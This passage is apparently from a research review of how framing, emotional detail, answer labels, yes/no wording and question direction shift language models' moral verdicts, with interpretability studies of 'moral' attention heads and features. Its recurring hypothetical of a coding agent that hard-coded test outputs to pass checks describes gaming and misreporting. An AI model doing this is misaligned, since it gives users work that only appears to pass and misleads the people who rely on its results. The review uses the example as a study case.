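Sauter and Schirmer gave 20 of the scenarios to 132 people, each of whom saw only one version of each scenario. The share who chose to break the rule rose by 10.5 points with emotional detail, 12.2 points with personal closeness and 8.3 points when the text spelled out the benefits. Most of the respondents were European and under 35.

People's shifts were about the same size as those of many models, so this gives no reason to think that vivid suffering generally sways models more than people. Sauter and Schirmer emphasise that people responded most to closeness while most models responded most to benefits, but the differences between the three figures for people are small for a survey of this size.

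They also tested whether people and models changed their answers in the same scenarios. For emotional detail, the correlation was 0.61 for OpenHermes 2.5, 0.20 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and −0.12 for Llama 3.1 70B. Differences this large might suggest that some models respond to emotion in quite unhuman ways. But with four versions of each scenario, only about 33 people saw each one. If half of them chose each action, the standard error of the shift in a single scenario would be

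√(0.25 / 33 + 0.25 / 33) ≈ 0.12

That is slightly larger than the average shift from emotional detail. The human results for individual scenarios are therefore so imprecise that even a model that reacted exactly as people do could correlate poorly with them.

#### Concreteness

There is very little other evidence on vividness. Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, mainly studied how models' moral judgments change when several models discuss a dilemma. They also report a near-zero correlation with concreteness, or how directly language refers to things people can perceive.

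This is weak evidence against an effect of vividness, because a concrete word like "spoon" isn't necessarily moving. A correlation could also miss an effect that pushes some verdicts towards an action and others away from it, as the human studies suggest vivid detail can do. A more informative test would add vivid detail to one side of a dilemma at a time, and ask the model after each verdict to estimate how much harm had occurred. If the verdict changed and the estimate didn't, the vivid language would be a much more likely cause.

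### Who tells the story

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that changing how a story was told altered more verdicts than trivial edits did. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite each of their forum dilemmas in two ways. One rewrite kept the first person but removed the forum's slang and ended with a question such as "Am I at fault?" The other used the third person and called the narrator "the main person". Across both rewrites, 24.3% of verdicts changed, compared with 7.5% after trivial edits. The rate ranged from 17.2% for GPT-4.1 to 30.2% for Qwen2.5 72B.

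Much of this instability seems to have causes other than point of view, the explanation Van Nuenen and Sachdeva give. The original posts were already in the first person, so the first-person rewrite didn't change who was telling the story, but it still changed 21.3% of verdicts. The third-person rewrite changed 27.3%, only 6 percentage points more.

Both rewrites also came with different instructions and answer labels from the original posts. Models judged the original posts with the forum's own verdicts, such as "You're the Asshole", and the rewrites with labels such as "At_Fault" or "Main_At_Fault". "Asshole" is itself a loaded word that condemns a person, whereas someone can be at fault for a small mistake, so some verdicts may have changed because the models were answering a slightly different question. If the first-person rewrite is a fair control for the new style and labels, the change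 of viewpoint may account for only a small part of the 24.3%. A direct test would give both rewrites identical instructions and labels and count how often their verdicts differed.

Viewpoint can also be relevant evidence. Someone who describes their own quarrel has an interest in looking good, so a careful reader allows for omissions. A third-person account of the same events could come from a neutral witness, and readers of the rewritten text can't tell that it came from the narrator. After the rewrites, the models tended to move from blaming one side to blaming both or neither. A judge who mistook the narrator's account for a neutral one might also change their verdict, though we might expect them to side with the narrator more often.

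The rewrites also made the models' explanations sound slightly more confident. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva measured confidence by counting words such as "clearly" and subtracting words such as "perhaps". The third-person versions raised this score by 0.082 per 100 words, the largest increase for any edit. That is about one extra confident word, or one fewer cautious word, per 1,200 words, which few users would notice.

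#### How narrators talk about themselves

A narrator can also influence the judge by commenting on the events. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva added six kinds of comment, and reports that other people disapproved, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted", shifted the most blame to the narrator. These reports raised the share of verdicts that blamed only the narrator by 4.3 percentage points. Part of this increase may be reasonable, because friends' opinions are some evidence about a quarrel, especially if the friends know both sides.

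Adding a sentence in which the narrator defended themselves, such as "I don't think I did anything wrong here", raised the share of verdicts that blamed only the narrator by 1.9 percentage points. Trivial edits moved blame about equally in both directions, so the increase doesn't seem to come from editing alone.

In one post, a man questions his girlfriend's decision to drink tea because caffeine often makes her severely anxious. He ends by asking whether he was wrong. Three of the four models originally answered that nobody was at fault. When the researchers replaced his question with a statement that he had done nothing wrong, three models blamed him, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet called him "paternalistic". His remark to his girlfriend was the same in both versions. His certainty might be a reason to worry that he would keep pressuring her, but not to condemn the original remark. Verdicts on this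 dilemma also changed unusually often, 26 times out of a possible 44 across all the edits and models.

Remorse may not always soften a model's verdict. In Saim and Jiang's experiment, it often made an act more acceptable. But when van Nuenen and Sachdeva's narrators criticised themselves, with sentences such as "I feel like I messed up here", verdicts shifted towards blaming them. The wording may explain the difference. "Feeling remorse" describes an emotion, which a model could treat as a sign of good character. "I messed up" is a judgment from the person who knows most about what happened, and a model could treat it as a confession. The two studies also used different models and asked different questions, so testing this explanation would require putting both phrases into the same stories.

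### A sympathetic defendant

A sympathetic portrayal of the person being judged doesn't always affect a model's verdict. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that other researchers had previously given to 31 US federal judges. Its four versions varied how sympathetically the text portrayed the defendant and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent. The portrayal influenced the human judges, but precedent did not. GPT-4o followed precedent, and the portrayal did not affect its decisions.

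This experiment tests the effect of irrelevant emotion better than most of the experiments with everyday dilemmas, because a defendant's likeability has little bearing on whether a court applied the law correctly, whereas remorse or a hostage's screams may be relevant to a moral verdict. Its result also contradicts any general claim that emotional framing sways models more than people.

However, the result covers only one model and one legal case. Precedent gave GPT-4o a clear rule. If that rule settled nearly every answer, a choice between upholding and overturning the conviction might not show a small effect of sympathy. Most posts on r/AmItheAsshole offer no such rule. The coding agent's case could resemble either, depending on whether the description includes an explicit instruction from the user. A researcher could test this by adding the same sympathetic details to two versions of the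 agent's story, one with a clear instruction not to hard-code the outputs and one that leaves the user's wishes unstated.

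## Option order, answer labels and the direction of the question

The edits discussed so far changed the description of a case or the text around it. A verdict can also change when the case stays the same but the question presents the possible answers differently. *Response-form bias* is the influence that the order of the options, their labels or the wording of the question has on the answer.

### Two accidents and two labels

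Oh and Demberg studied this bias by repeating Takemoto's experiment on driverless cars. In each scenario, a car's brakes fail and it must kill one of two groups, such as three elderly pedestrians crossing on a red light or two adults and a boy inside the car. The model has to reply "Case 1" or "Case 2". Takemoto used many such choices to estimate how strongly models preferred, for example, to save people over pets or the young over the old.

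Oh and Demberg tested Llama 2 7B, a small open model from Meta, and got nearly the same results as Takemoto had. They then replaced the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)", and almost all of the model's apparent preferences reversed. With the new labels, it nearly always chose (B) or gave an invalid answer.

A model that always chooses (B) shouldn't appear to prefer any group if each group is equally likely to appear under either label. Takemoto's scenarios didn't meet this condition. When the choice was between pets and people, Case 1 saved the pets about three times as often as Case 2 did, so a model that habitually answered "Case 1" would have seemed to value pets above people.

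After balancing the scenarios, Oh and Demberg tested four open models on 16 versions of the prompt. These are some of the shares of choices that changed from the original version:

| Change to the prompt | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Case 1" and "Case 2" become "(A)" and "(B)" | 53% | 38% | 36% | 20% |
| The labels swap, but the accidents stay in place | 65% | 10% | 39% | 37% |
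| The accidents swap places, but the labels stay in order | 52% | 78% | 43% | 19% |
| The instruction to reply in one word becomes a question | 69% | 9% | 30% | 11% |

Llama 3.1 70B made the same choice under all 16 versions in 12.6% of scenarios, and the smaller models did so in 1.3% or less. Some of the inconsistency may be due to chance, since the models sampled their answers with some randomness.

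Mistral 7B usually chose the same accident when the labels were swapped and the other accident when the two swapped places. Oh and Demberg interpret this as a preference for a particular label, but a preference for a particular position fits better. Always picking the accident printed first would produce this pattern, but always picking "Case 1" would have made the model switch accidents when the labels were swapped.

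The models were much more accurate when one option killed people and the other spared them, which shows that they could follow the instructions. Oh and Demberg conclude that the models can't reliably make moral judgments in dilemmas. That may be true of these models, but a model could also have a stable view and fail to express it when choosing an answer label.

### The bias towards "no"

Models can also be biased towards one answer to yes/no questions. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave people and models the same dilemmas and varied what "yes" and "no" meant. For example, someone who answers "no" to "Should the doctor give the drug?" should normally answer "yes" to "Should the doctor withhold the drug?" Unlike people, the models leaned towards "no", so the action they favoured could depend on the direction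 of the question. Asking each question hundreds of times didn't remove the bias.

They also found that, compared with people, models had a stronger *omission bias*, the tendency to judge harm caused by acting more harshly than equal harm caused by doing nothing.

Huang (2026), in *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording*, took it as given that models lean towards "no" and asked why. Suppose a model reads about the agent that hard-coded its test outputs and is then asked, "Do you approve of what the agent did? Answer yes or no." If the model answers "no", it may disapprove of the agent's conduct, favour the word "no" regardless of its meaning, or favour whichever option comes last. Repeating the question can't distinguish these explanations, because all three predict the same answer.

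A later, much larger version of the paper separates them. It is also the source of the rating formula in the first section. It covers 1,353,104 trials on ten frontier models in 23 configurations, which differ in model or reasoning settings. Each of its 20 dilemmas sets a moral rule against a better overall outcome, and 19 use Cheung and colleagues' text word for word. Some models refused to answer the two dilemmas about a vet, so the main results cover the other 18.

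#### Separating the stance from the bias

Huang asks each question in two directions. For the coding agent, these could be "Do you approve of what the agent did?" and "Do you oppose what the agent did?" Let *p₊* be the probability that the model sides with the agent when "yes" is the favourable answer, and *p₋* the probability that it does so when "no" is the favourable answer. Then:

z = p₊ + p₋ − 1

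b = p₊ − p₋

The stance, *z*, runs from −1 (always against the agent) to 1 (always in favour). The bias, *b*, is positive if the model leans towards "yes" and negative if it leans towards "no".

These formulas work because the model's view of the agent affects both probabilities in the same direction, while a preference for "yes" raises one and lowers the other:

p₊ = ½ + z/2 + b/2

p₋ = ½ + z/2 − b/2

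Adding the two lines cancels the bias, and subtracting one from the other cancels the stance.

Suppose a model says "yes" to "Do you approve?" 30% of the time and "no" to "Do you oppose?" 70% of the time. Its stance is 0.30 + 0.70 − 1 = 0, which means it has no overall view of the agent, and its bias is 0.30 − 0.70 = −0.40. But a researcher who asked only the first question would report that the model usually condemned the agent, and one who asked only the second would report that it usually didn't.

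#### Separating the word from its position

In both of those questions, "no" was also the last option. To separate the word from its position, the researcher asks both questions again with "Answer no or yes." Suppose *p₊* is now 0.40 and *p₋* is 0.60, which gives a bias of −0.20. A preference for the word "no" works in the same direction in both orders, but a preference for the last option now favours "yes". So the average of the two biases gives the pull of the word, and half the difference gives the pull of the position:

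word = (−0.40 + −0.20) / 2 = −0.30

position = (−0.40 − −0.20) / 2 = −0.10

Together they make up the original bias of −0.40.

For Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning, Huang measured a bias of −0.91 when "yes" came first. The word accounted for −0.70 and its position for −0.21. A bias of b corresponds to an average "yes" share of (1 + b) / 2 across the two directions of the question, so the model said "yes" only about 4.5% of the time. It usually denied approving of an action and also denied opposing it. The exact size of the bias is uncertain because the model gave enough usable answers for only 42.6% of the planned comparisons.

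Answering "no" to both questions can be sensible, because someone who is torn about an action may neither approve of it nor oppose it. Huang gives two good reasons to doubt that this explains the result. First, the pull towards "no" largely disappeared when arbitrary labels replaced "yes" and "no", although a torn judge would still have wanted to give the negative answer. Second, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini were both close to undecided on nearly all the dilemmas, but GPT-5.4-mini's pull towards the word "no" was only −0.03 when it didn't reason first.

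Extended reasoning usually reduced large biases, moving Sonnet 4.5's bias 0.70 closer to zero. In Sonnet 4.6, maximum reasoning reduced the position pull from −0.13 to −0.02 but had no clear effect on the word pull. With reasoning turned on at low effort, Sonnet 4.6 still produced none on 96.5% of calls.

#### Separating the word from the verdict

The word "no" still goes with the negative verdict when the order of the options is reversed. Huang therefore also told models to answer with a single letter. "A" meant "yes" and "B" meant "no" in half of the prompts, and the reverse in the other half. Huang also varied the direction of the question and the order of the options, which made eight versions. Preferences for the letter A, for the first option and for the affirmative verdict each produce a different pattern of answers across the eight versions.

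GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning had a pull of +0.42 towards the affirmative verdict, which corresponds to affirming about 71% of the questions, averaged over "approve" and "oppose". The ordinary yes/no test showed a bias of only −0.08, so that test alone would have made the model look almost unbiased. The pull fell to +0.32 at low reasoning effort and +0.22 at high effort. It was positive for all five sets of labels at all three levels of effort.

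Huang's July version reported almost no pull towards either verdict in any frontier model, but it didn't test Luna. In the later tests, Luna's pull shrank to between +0.07 and +0.13 when Huang reworded the whole question instead of replacing "approve" with "oppose", and the confidence intervals included zero. The +0.42 may therefore reflect how Luna handles those two verbs more than a general tendency to agree.

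The biases vary a great deal between models, so a single correction for "no" bias wouldn't work for all of them. Twenty of the 23 configurations still had at least one clear bias after adjustment for the number of tests. The exceptions were both Gemini models and the high-effort setting of GPT-5.5.

### Why close cases suffer most

A bias has little room to affect a verdict that is already almost certain. Huang describes this with a formula:

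p₊ = σ((θ + m) / s) and p₋ = σ((θ − m) / s)

Here, *θ* is the stance calculated from the model's ratings, *m* is the strength of the bias on the same scale, and *s* measures how gradually the yes/no answer changes with the stance. The function *σ*(*x*) = 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability.

In an invented example, a model has *m* = −0.2 and *s* = 0.2. If its stance is exactly neutral, *p₊* is 0.27 and *p₋* is 0.73, a difference of 46 percentage points. If its stance is strongly favourable, at 0.8, the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.99, a difference of 4 points. The model is equally biased in both cases, but the direction of the question changes which verdict is more likely only when the stance is neutral.

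This makes a low average bias hard to interpret. GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning had a low average even though 17 of the 18 dilemmas were close calls for it, which is good evidence that it was robust. Gemini 3 Flash also had a low average, but only three dilemmas were close calls for it. Huang's fitted formula suggests that Gemini had large biases towards the word "no" and towards the first option, which partly cancelled out. Its verdicts might therefore be much less stable on harder cases.

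A researcher might choose close cases, such as hard-coding when nobody has said what the user wanted, because loaded words are most likely to matter there. But response-form bias is also strongest in those cases.

### Negated questions

Models that grade other models' output have the same problem. In *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models whether each of 1,000 texts was toxic, and separately whether it was "non-toxic". A consistent judge would answer "yes" to one question and "no" to the other. GPT-5 contradicted itself on 2.1% of the texts and GPT-4o on 5.5%, while Qwen 2.5 14B did so on 70.9%. The smaller Qwen 2.5 7B contradicted itself on 5.7%, so larger models aren't always more consistent.

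The researchers also reversed questions about whether answers were truthful, whether sentences were grammatical and whether responses gave usable help with a prohibited goal. Averaged over the four tasks, contradiction rates ran from 5.7% for GPT-5-mini to 66.3% for Llama 3.2 1B. Llama models leaned towards agreeing with the question by at most 2.4 percentage points, and OpenAI's models leaned towards rejecting it by at most 1.4. Hwang and colleagues emphasise this difference, but the leanings are so small that many contradictions towards agreement must have been offset by contradictions towards rejection.

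These tasks have fairly definite answers, so they don't show how often a judge would contradict itself on a moral question. Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Syntactic Framing Fragility*, tested 23 models on 14 moral dilemmas, such as whether to put safety before jobs. Models agreed or disagreed with a proposal in four forms:

- They should do the action.
- They should not do the action.
- They should pursue a goal even if it means doing the action.
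- They should not pursue the goal if it means doing the action.

Elkins and Chun count agreement with a positive proposal, or disagreement with a negative one, as endorsing the action. They subtract the lowest endorsement rate among the four forms from the highest. The average difference across 39,975 decisions was 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the small open models scored about 2.2 times as high as the commercial ones. Newer models weren't always more consistent. In the financial dilemmas, GPT-5.1 scored 0 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.98.

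Chance alone would produce some difference, because each rate comes from about 30 answers. If a model endorsed the action half the time under every form, its highest and lowest measured rates would still differ by about 0.19 on average. That is well below 0.52 but close to 0.2, the limit Elkins and Chun set for a "robust" model.

A more serious problem is that the four forms don't mean quite the same thing. The last two also mention a goal, which gives a reason for the action. Even in the simple pair, rejecting one statement isn't logically equivalent to accepting the other. Someone who thinks an engineer is allowed but not required to report a colleague can reject both "They should report the colleague" and "They should not report the colleague". The scoring would count the second rejection as an endorsement of reporting.

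In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun (2026) acknowledge both problems and use human coders to estimate how much they matter. Counting agreement and disagreement overstated real endorsement by 38%. Only one of the 198 human-coded labels was an explicit judgment that the action was permissible, so the overcount probably came mostly from refusals and hedged answers. In 13% of the coded responses, the model's reasoning contradicted its decision.

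In that study, four small open models endorsed the action 24% of the time when the proposal said "should" and 77% of the time when it said "should not". Disagreeing with a "should not" proposal counts as endorsing the action, so the models disagreed with 76% of the positive proposals and 77% of the negative ones. They may have overlooked the word "not" or tended to disagree with whatever they read, much as Sonnet 4.5 tended to answer "no". In either case, the difference doesn't show that they changed their view of the action.

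### "Should I?" and "Is it permissible?"

Some changes to a question more clearly alter its meaning. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, asked OpenAI models about the trolley problem, in which pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. GPT-4o said "yes" 14% of the time when the prompt named the problem and asked "Should I pull the lever?", and 99% of the time when it asked "Is it morally permissible to pull the lever?"

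In 69% of cases, GPT-4o refused to answer the original question or gave no clear answer, rather than saying "no". Himmelreich attributes this to safety training, which may make the model reluctant to advise a user to do something that will kill someone. That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o always said "yes" when the prompt described the scenario in full and still asked "Should I pull the lever?"

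Someone can also think that pulling the lever is permissible without thinking that anyone should do it, so the difference between the two questions is not purely a framing effect. But a researcher who treated every answer other than "yes" as a moral objection would badly misread GPT-4o's responses to the original question.

GPT-4o's share of "yes" answers to the original question fell from 30% to 14% in nine days, although the prompt and the model version stayed the same. Himmelreich suspects that OpenAI changed its safety filters or another part of its service. If a researcher tested "cheated" one week and a neutral description the next, a change like this could be mistaken for an effect of the word.

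### Doing nothing

Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, tested the preference for inaction with 218 pairs of questions. In one pair, a driver has hit and badly injured a deer. In the first version, a friend who knows how to put the deer down is waiting for the driver's decision, and the question is whether to have the friend do it. In the second, the friend is about to put the deer down, and the question is whether to stop the friend.

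A model should answer "yes" and then "no" if it favors ending the deer's suffering, or "no" and then "yes" if it opposes killing the deer. If it answers "no" to both, the deer goes on suffering in the first version and dies in the second. Lee and colleagues count this as omission bias. Among the eight models in the main test, the rate ran from 6.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55.0% for Gemma 3 12B. In additional tests, it was 6.0% for GPT-4o, 17.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 25.2% for GLM-4.6.

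These rates would be lower for a more typical set of dilemmas. The researchers kept only scenarios on which a model gave conflicting answers when it played different moral philosophers. The average rate for the eight main models was about 30% on these scenarios, compared with 17% on a random sample from the full collection.

The larger problem is that "no" always meant doing nothing. A model biased towards answering "no" would get a high score even if it had no preference for inaction. This matters especially for Sonnet 4.5, which showed a strong bias of this kind in Huang's study. The researchers could separate this bias from a preference for inaction by adding questions in which "yes" means doing nothing, such as "Will you let your friend go ahead?"

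Even a real preference for inaction may not be a mistake. Many people think causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. If they are right, the two versions of a dilemma describe morally different acts, and "no" may be a defensible answer to both.

Lee and colleagues also tried to reduce omission bias. Asking models to think step by step cut its average rate from 30.0% to 14.0%. Consistent answers rose only from 63.7% to 71.7%, because some of the improvement was a shift to the opposite bias. The share of pairs in which models chose to intervene both times rose from 6.2% to 14.3%. Telling models to imagine the reversed version of the dilemma raised the rate of omission bias to 56.7%. This prompt asked for a tentative answer first, and Lee and colleagues suggest that the models then reasoned their way back to it.

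### Ratings and free text

Rating questions don't require a model to choose between "yes" and "no". In Huang's study, a model's stance on a dilemma typically varied by 0.10 to 0.21 across equivalent rating questions, on a scale from −1 to 1. By comparison, the yes/no bias reached 0.91. The highest and lowest stances in each configuration were at least 1.35 apart, so the form of the rating question mattered much less than the dilemma.

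Consistent ratings could be uninformative if a model gave every dilemma the same middling score. Nemotron 3 Nano, an open model that Huang tested separately, nearly did this when it didn't reason first. But the frontier models' ratings differed clearly between dilemmas and sometimes showed real disagreements between models. In one dilemma about Rwanda, Gemini 3 Flash rated breaking the moral rule at +0.99, while the frontier models averaged −0.67. Gemini also chose to break the rule when it answered in its own words, so it hadn't just misread the scale.

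In the free-text format, Huang told models not to answer with "yes", "no" or a letter. The two model families that transcribed the answers agreed on 99.3% of them. They never recorded opposite choices for the 22,471 answers that both classed as decisive, and all 159 disagreements were about whether the model had committed to a course of action. In the typical configuration, the free-text choices correlated with the ratings at 0.87.

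Elkins and Chun are more sceptical of using a model to interpret answers, because the one they tested turned refusals and hedged answers into definite verdicts. The two findings are compatible, since models may be good at telling which side a decisive answer takes but much worse at recognising an indecisive one. Researchers could let models interpret the clear answers and have people check the borderline ones.

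When a model gives a rating or a free-text answer, a preference for the word "no" or the last option can't directly determine its verdict. But Huang's ratings still depended somewhat on the question's wording, and a free-text answer can depend on how the prompt asks for a decision.

### Testing "cheated" with a biased question

These experiments test how the way researchers ask for a verdict affects the answer. They don't show that words such as "cheated" make models condemn an act. Huang kept the text of each dilemma the same and changed only the question, and Hwang and colleagues say their study doesn't cover euphemisms. If a model answers "no" when asked whether it approves of an agent that "cheated", response-form bias might explain the answer even if the word had no effect.

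A researcher can deal with part of the problem by asking the same question about a version with "cheated" and a version with neutral wording. The bias then applies to both, but it doesn't necessarily cancel out. Take the invented model from earlier, with *m* = −0.2 and *s* = 0.2, and suppose that "cheated" lowers its stance towards the agent from 0.3 to 0.1. These are the probabilities that it sides with the agent:

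| Question | Neutral wording | "Cheated" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you approve?" | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| "Do you oppose?" | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.11 |

The word "cheated" changes the model's stance by the same amount in both rows, but its measured effect is more than twice as large when the question is "Do you approve?" If the researcher recorded only the more likely answer, the word would appear to reverse the verdict under one question and have no effect under the other.

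A better test would combine the two wordings and two sets of facts described earlier with both directions of the question and both orders of the options, making 16 prompts for each case. The researcher would run them in random order over the same period, so that a change in the service couldn't affect one wording more than the other, and would also collect ratings of the same descriptions. If "cheated" lowered both the stance in all four forms of the question and the ratings, response-form bias would be an unlikely explanation.

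## Whether a model's internal components respond to moral content or to moral words

Experiments on a model's answers can show that the word "cheated" makes its verdicts harsher, but they can't easily show how. The word might lead the model to infer that the agent broke a rule, or it might push the answer towards "wrong" whatever the agent did. With open models, researchers can inspect and change the internal computation to try to tell which is happening. The most thorough study of this kind examines the word "morally" rather than "cheat", so it addresses a related but different question.

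### Heads, patching and features

A language model processes text in layers, each of which produces a list of numbers, called the *hidden state*, for every token. The model computes the next word from the hidden state of the last token. *Attention heads* are the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. For a model to complete "Mocking a crying child at the playground is morally", some heads have to carry information about "mocking" to the last token. Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, has 512 heads.

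*Activation patching* measures what a head contributes. Liga and colleagues run a model on the phrase about mocking, but replace one head's output with the output it produced for "Comforting a crying child at the playground is morally". If the answer becomes more approving, that head accounts for some of the difference between the model's answers to the two phrases. They score each answer by adding up the probabilities of 14 approving words, such as "justified", and subtracting those of 14 disapproving words, such as "wrong".

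Suppose the score is 0.4 for comforting and −0.5 for mocking. If copying one head's output raises the mocking score to −0.41, the head's effect is 0.09. Liga and colleagues divide this by the total size of all the heads' effects on the same pair. If the total is 3.0, the head's share is 3%.

The analysis uses shares because raw effects are misleading. In an early test on Llama-3.2-1B, 442 of the 512 heads had significantly larger raw effects on moral phrases than on neutral ones. Because the difference was so widespread, it didn't show that these heads specialize in moral phrases.

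Individual numbers in a hidden state rarely correspond to anything recognisable. A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network that learns to approximate each hidden state as a sum of a few patterns, called *features*, from a large collection called a *dictionary*. Some features are easy to interpret, such as one that becomes active on words about theft.

### What a "moral" head might respond to

Suppose a researcher finds a head that changes how a model completes "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally". The prompt concerns a moral matter, asks for a judgment of someone's conduct and contains the word "morally". Each of these could explain the head's effect, and each explanation makes a different prediction:

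| The head responds to | Predicted share of the effect |
|---|---|
| Moral content | Larger for moral phrases than for other judgments, with or without "morally" |
| Any judgment by a norm | About equal for moral and other judgments, with or without "morally" |
| The word "morally" | Large only when the prompt contains the word |

Liga and colleagues tested these predictions with the 227 minimal pairs that their five annotators had validated. In 80 pairs the difference is moral. In 107 it concerns another norm, such as prudence (inspecting or forgetting a tent before a camping trip) or manners (greeting or avoiding the host of a party). The other 40 describe better and worse things, such as a harvest after steady rain or after drought. They presented each phrase twice, once ending in "is morally" and once ending in "is".

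The 14 models came from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families and had between 1 and 14 billion parameters. The researchers had already used a separate set of pairs to pick the ten heads in each model that looked most specific to morality.

The models seem to use these heads to judge both moral violations, such as theft, and breaches of other norms, such as a rude remark. When the prompt contained "morally", the heads' share on moral pairs was 1.00 times their share on pairs about other norms, with a 97.5% confidence interval of 0.92 to 1.07. Without the word, the ratio was 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96). The heads were also doing more than detecting "morally", because without it their share was still four to five times that of ten random heads.

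The heads may be involved in more than judgments by a norm. Another 58 pairs described something good or bad happening to a person, such as winning or losing a raffle, with no conduct to judge. Without the word "morally", the heads had the same share on these pairs as on the pairs about norms. This suggests that the heads help the models tell good from bad quite generally.

To test whether the models depend on these heads, the researchers replaced the heads' outputs with their averages across all prompts. With "morally" in the prompt, this reduced the gap by a median of 23% on moral pairs and 28% on pairs about other norms. They also tried 400 one-sentence scenarios from ETHICS, a benchmark written by other researchers. Removing the ten heads reduced the average difference in score between acceptable and unacceptable scenarios by 37% to 39%, depending on the prompt, while removing ten random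 heads reduced it by 1% to 3%.

Without the heads, the models' verdicts were much less pronounced, but the models could still mostly tell acceptable scenarios from unacceptable ones. With "morally" in the prompt, the chance that a random acceptable scenario scored higher than a random unacceptable one fell only from 0.90 to 0.86.

The results are also less clear when a model has to choose between two options, as in many of the experiments on verdicts. When the 14 models chose by letter between the better and worse versions of a moral pair, only 6 had a larger drop in the preference after removing the ten heads than after removing any of 20 random sets.

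### Features that follow the word "morally"

The features gave a different result. Liga and colleagues had used 14 dictionaries for seven of the models to collect features that separated moral prompts from neutral ones, but most of these features responded to the word "morally".

When a phrase about something like a harvest ended in "is morally", the features were 70% to 99% as active as they were for a moral phrase with the same ending. When a moral phrase ended in "is", their activity fell to between 1% and 33% of its level with "morally". The researchers also tried other wordings on the moral pairs:

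| Wording | Median activity relative to "is morally" |
|---|---|
| "… is ethically" | 79% |
| "… is socially" | 50% |
| "… is logically" | 31% |
| "Morally speaking, … is" | 18% |
| "… is" | 16% |

The position of the word "morally" also mattered. The researchers measured the features at the last token, and moving the word to the start of the sentence left the features almost as inactive as removing it did.

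The confusion came from the original comparison, in which the moral prompts all ended in "is morally" while most of the neutral ones ended in a phrase such as "is typically". Any feature that detected the last word therefore separated the two groups. When the researchers instead compared moral pairs with pairs about other norms, all ending in "is morally", they found a smaller set of features that mostly responded more strongly to moral content.

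This doesn't show that the models have few features for moral content. The dictionaries approximated each hidden state fairly well but missed most of the change between the two versions of a pair, so they could easily have missed a feature that distinguished comforting from mocking.

### Setting the question and describing the act

In a prompt, "morally" tells the model which standard to apply, while "cheated" describes the act. "Morally" appears in both versions of a pair, and removing it doesn't change what anyone did. A model that responds strongly to "morally" may just be answering the question, whereas a strong response to "cheated" could reflect either the word's tone or the facts it conveys.

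A word that changes what is being asked can still have a large effect. Adding "morally" raised the median gap between the better and worse versions from 0.71 to 1.00 for moral pairs and lowered it from 0.64 to 0.37 for pairs about things. The gap for other norms barely changed. The drop for things makes sense, since a harvest, for example, can't be morally good or bad. But these results don't show how much of a model's disapproval of hard-coding would disappear if the word "cheated" were removed.

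We also can't tell from the results for the heads whether they respond to moral content or to moral words. In many of the pairs, the changed word is loaded. "Mocking" expresses disapproval as well as describing an act, and so does "hacking" in a pair about trimming the hedges of a historic mansion. A head that carries the difference between "comforting" and "mocking" could be carrying information about the act, the tone of the word or both. If the same heads carry all disapproval, they may carry both the tone of "cheated" and the fact that the user had forbidden hard-coding.

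### Changing the act without a loaded word

Liga and colleagues also wrote 73 pairs that come closer to separating the effect of the wording from the effect of the act described. The two versions in each pair differ only in a word that is neither positive nor negative in itself, such as a number, or "with" in place of "without". An invented example is selling a car "with" or "without" a warning about its brakes. Any loaded words appear in both versions, so the tone of the changed word can't explain a difference in the verdict.

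They used these pairs to check an earlier result about neurons, the smallest units in a model. In each layer, they had picked the 25 neurons that most distinguished moral pairs from pairs about other norms, then replaced those neurons' activity with its average over pairs they hadn't used to pick the neurons. Without "morally" in the prompt, this weakened the preference for the better version of a moral pair by 5% to 9% in four Llama models and had little effect on the other pairs.

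The effect persisted with the 73 new pairs in two Llama models, so the neurons in those two weren't just responding to the tone of the changed words. However, the effect is small, and three language models, rather than the human annotators, checked the labels of these pairs. The language models were more lenient, so people might have rejected some of the pairs.

Another 23 sets of phrases keep the action the same but change who would suffer. One set contrasts driving off without fastening "your child's seatbelt" with driving off without fastening "your own seatbelt". Removing the neurons weakened judgments of both versions about equally, so the neurons seem to respond more to the situation than to whether the act is morally wrong or merely imprudent.

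Even these fairly small models sometimes responded to a morally relevant fact, whether the harm fell on others or on oneself, when the verb stayed the same. Each model saw the phrases with and without "morally", which gave 28 combinations of model and prompt. In 11 of them, the model judged the harm to others significantly more strongly than the harm to oneself, and none showed the reverse. The emotional pull of the word "child" can't fully explain this, because the word appears in both the safe and the unsafe version, and the researchers measured the gap between them.

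#### Reading the difference from hidden states

*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) comes closer to the case of "cheat" by changing the verb. The study uses a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to predict some property of a text from a model's hidden states. One set of 240 pairs swaps a loaded word for a neutral one, as in "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". Another set of 200 pairs keeps the verb and changes the motive, the person affected, the consequence or the roles. For example, a woman lies to her parents to protect her brother in one version and to humiliate him in the other.

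Late in the early-training period the study covers, probes on OLMo-2 1B, a small open model, correctly classified 96% of the texts with swapped verbs. But a classifier based only on which words each text contained reached 86%, so high accuracy on these texts is weak evidence that a model represents the act rather than the wording.

The pairs with a constant verb are harder. Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe on three of the four kinds of change and tested it on the fourth, which shared almost none of their contrasting words. The probe averaged 84.8% accuracy on the fully trained model, compared with 59.8% for the classifier that saw only words. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the model takes moral value from context.

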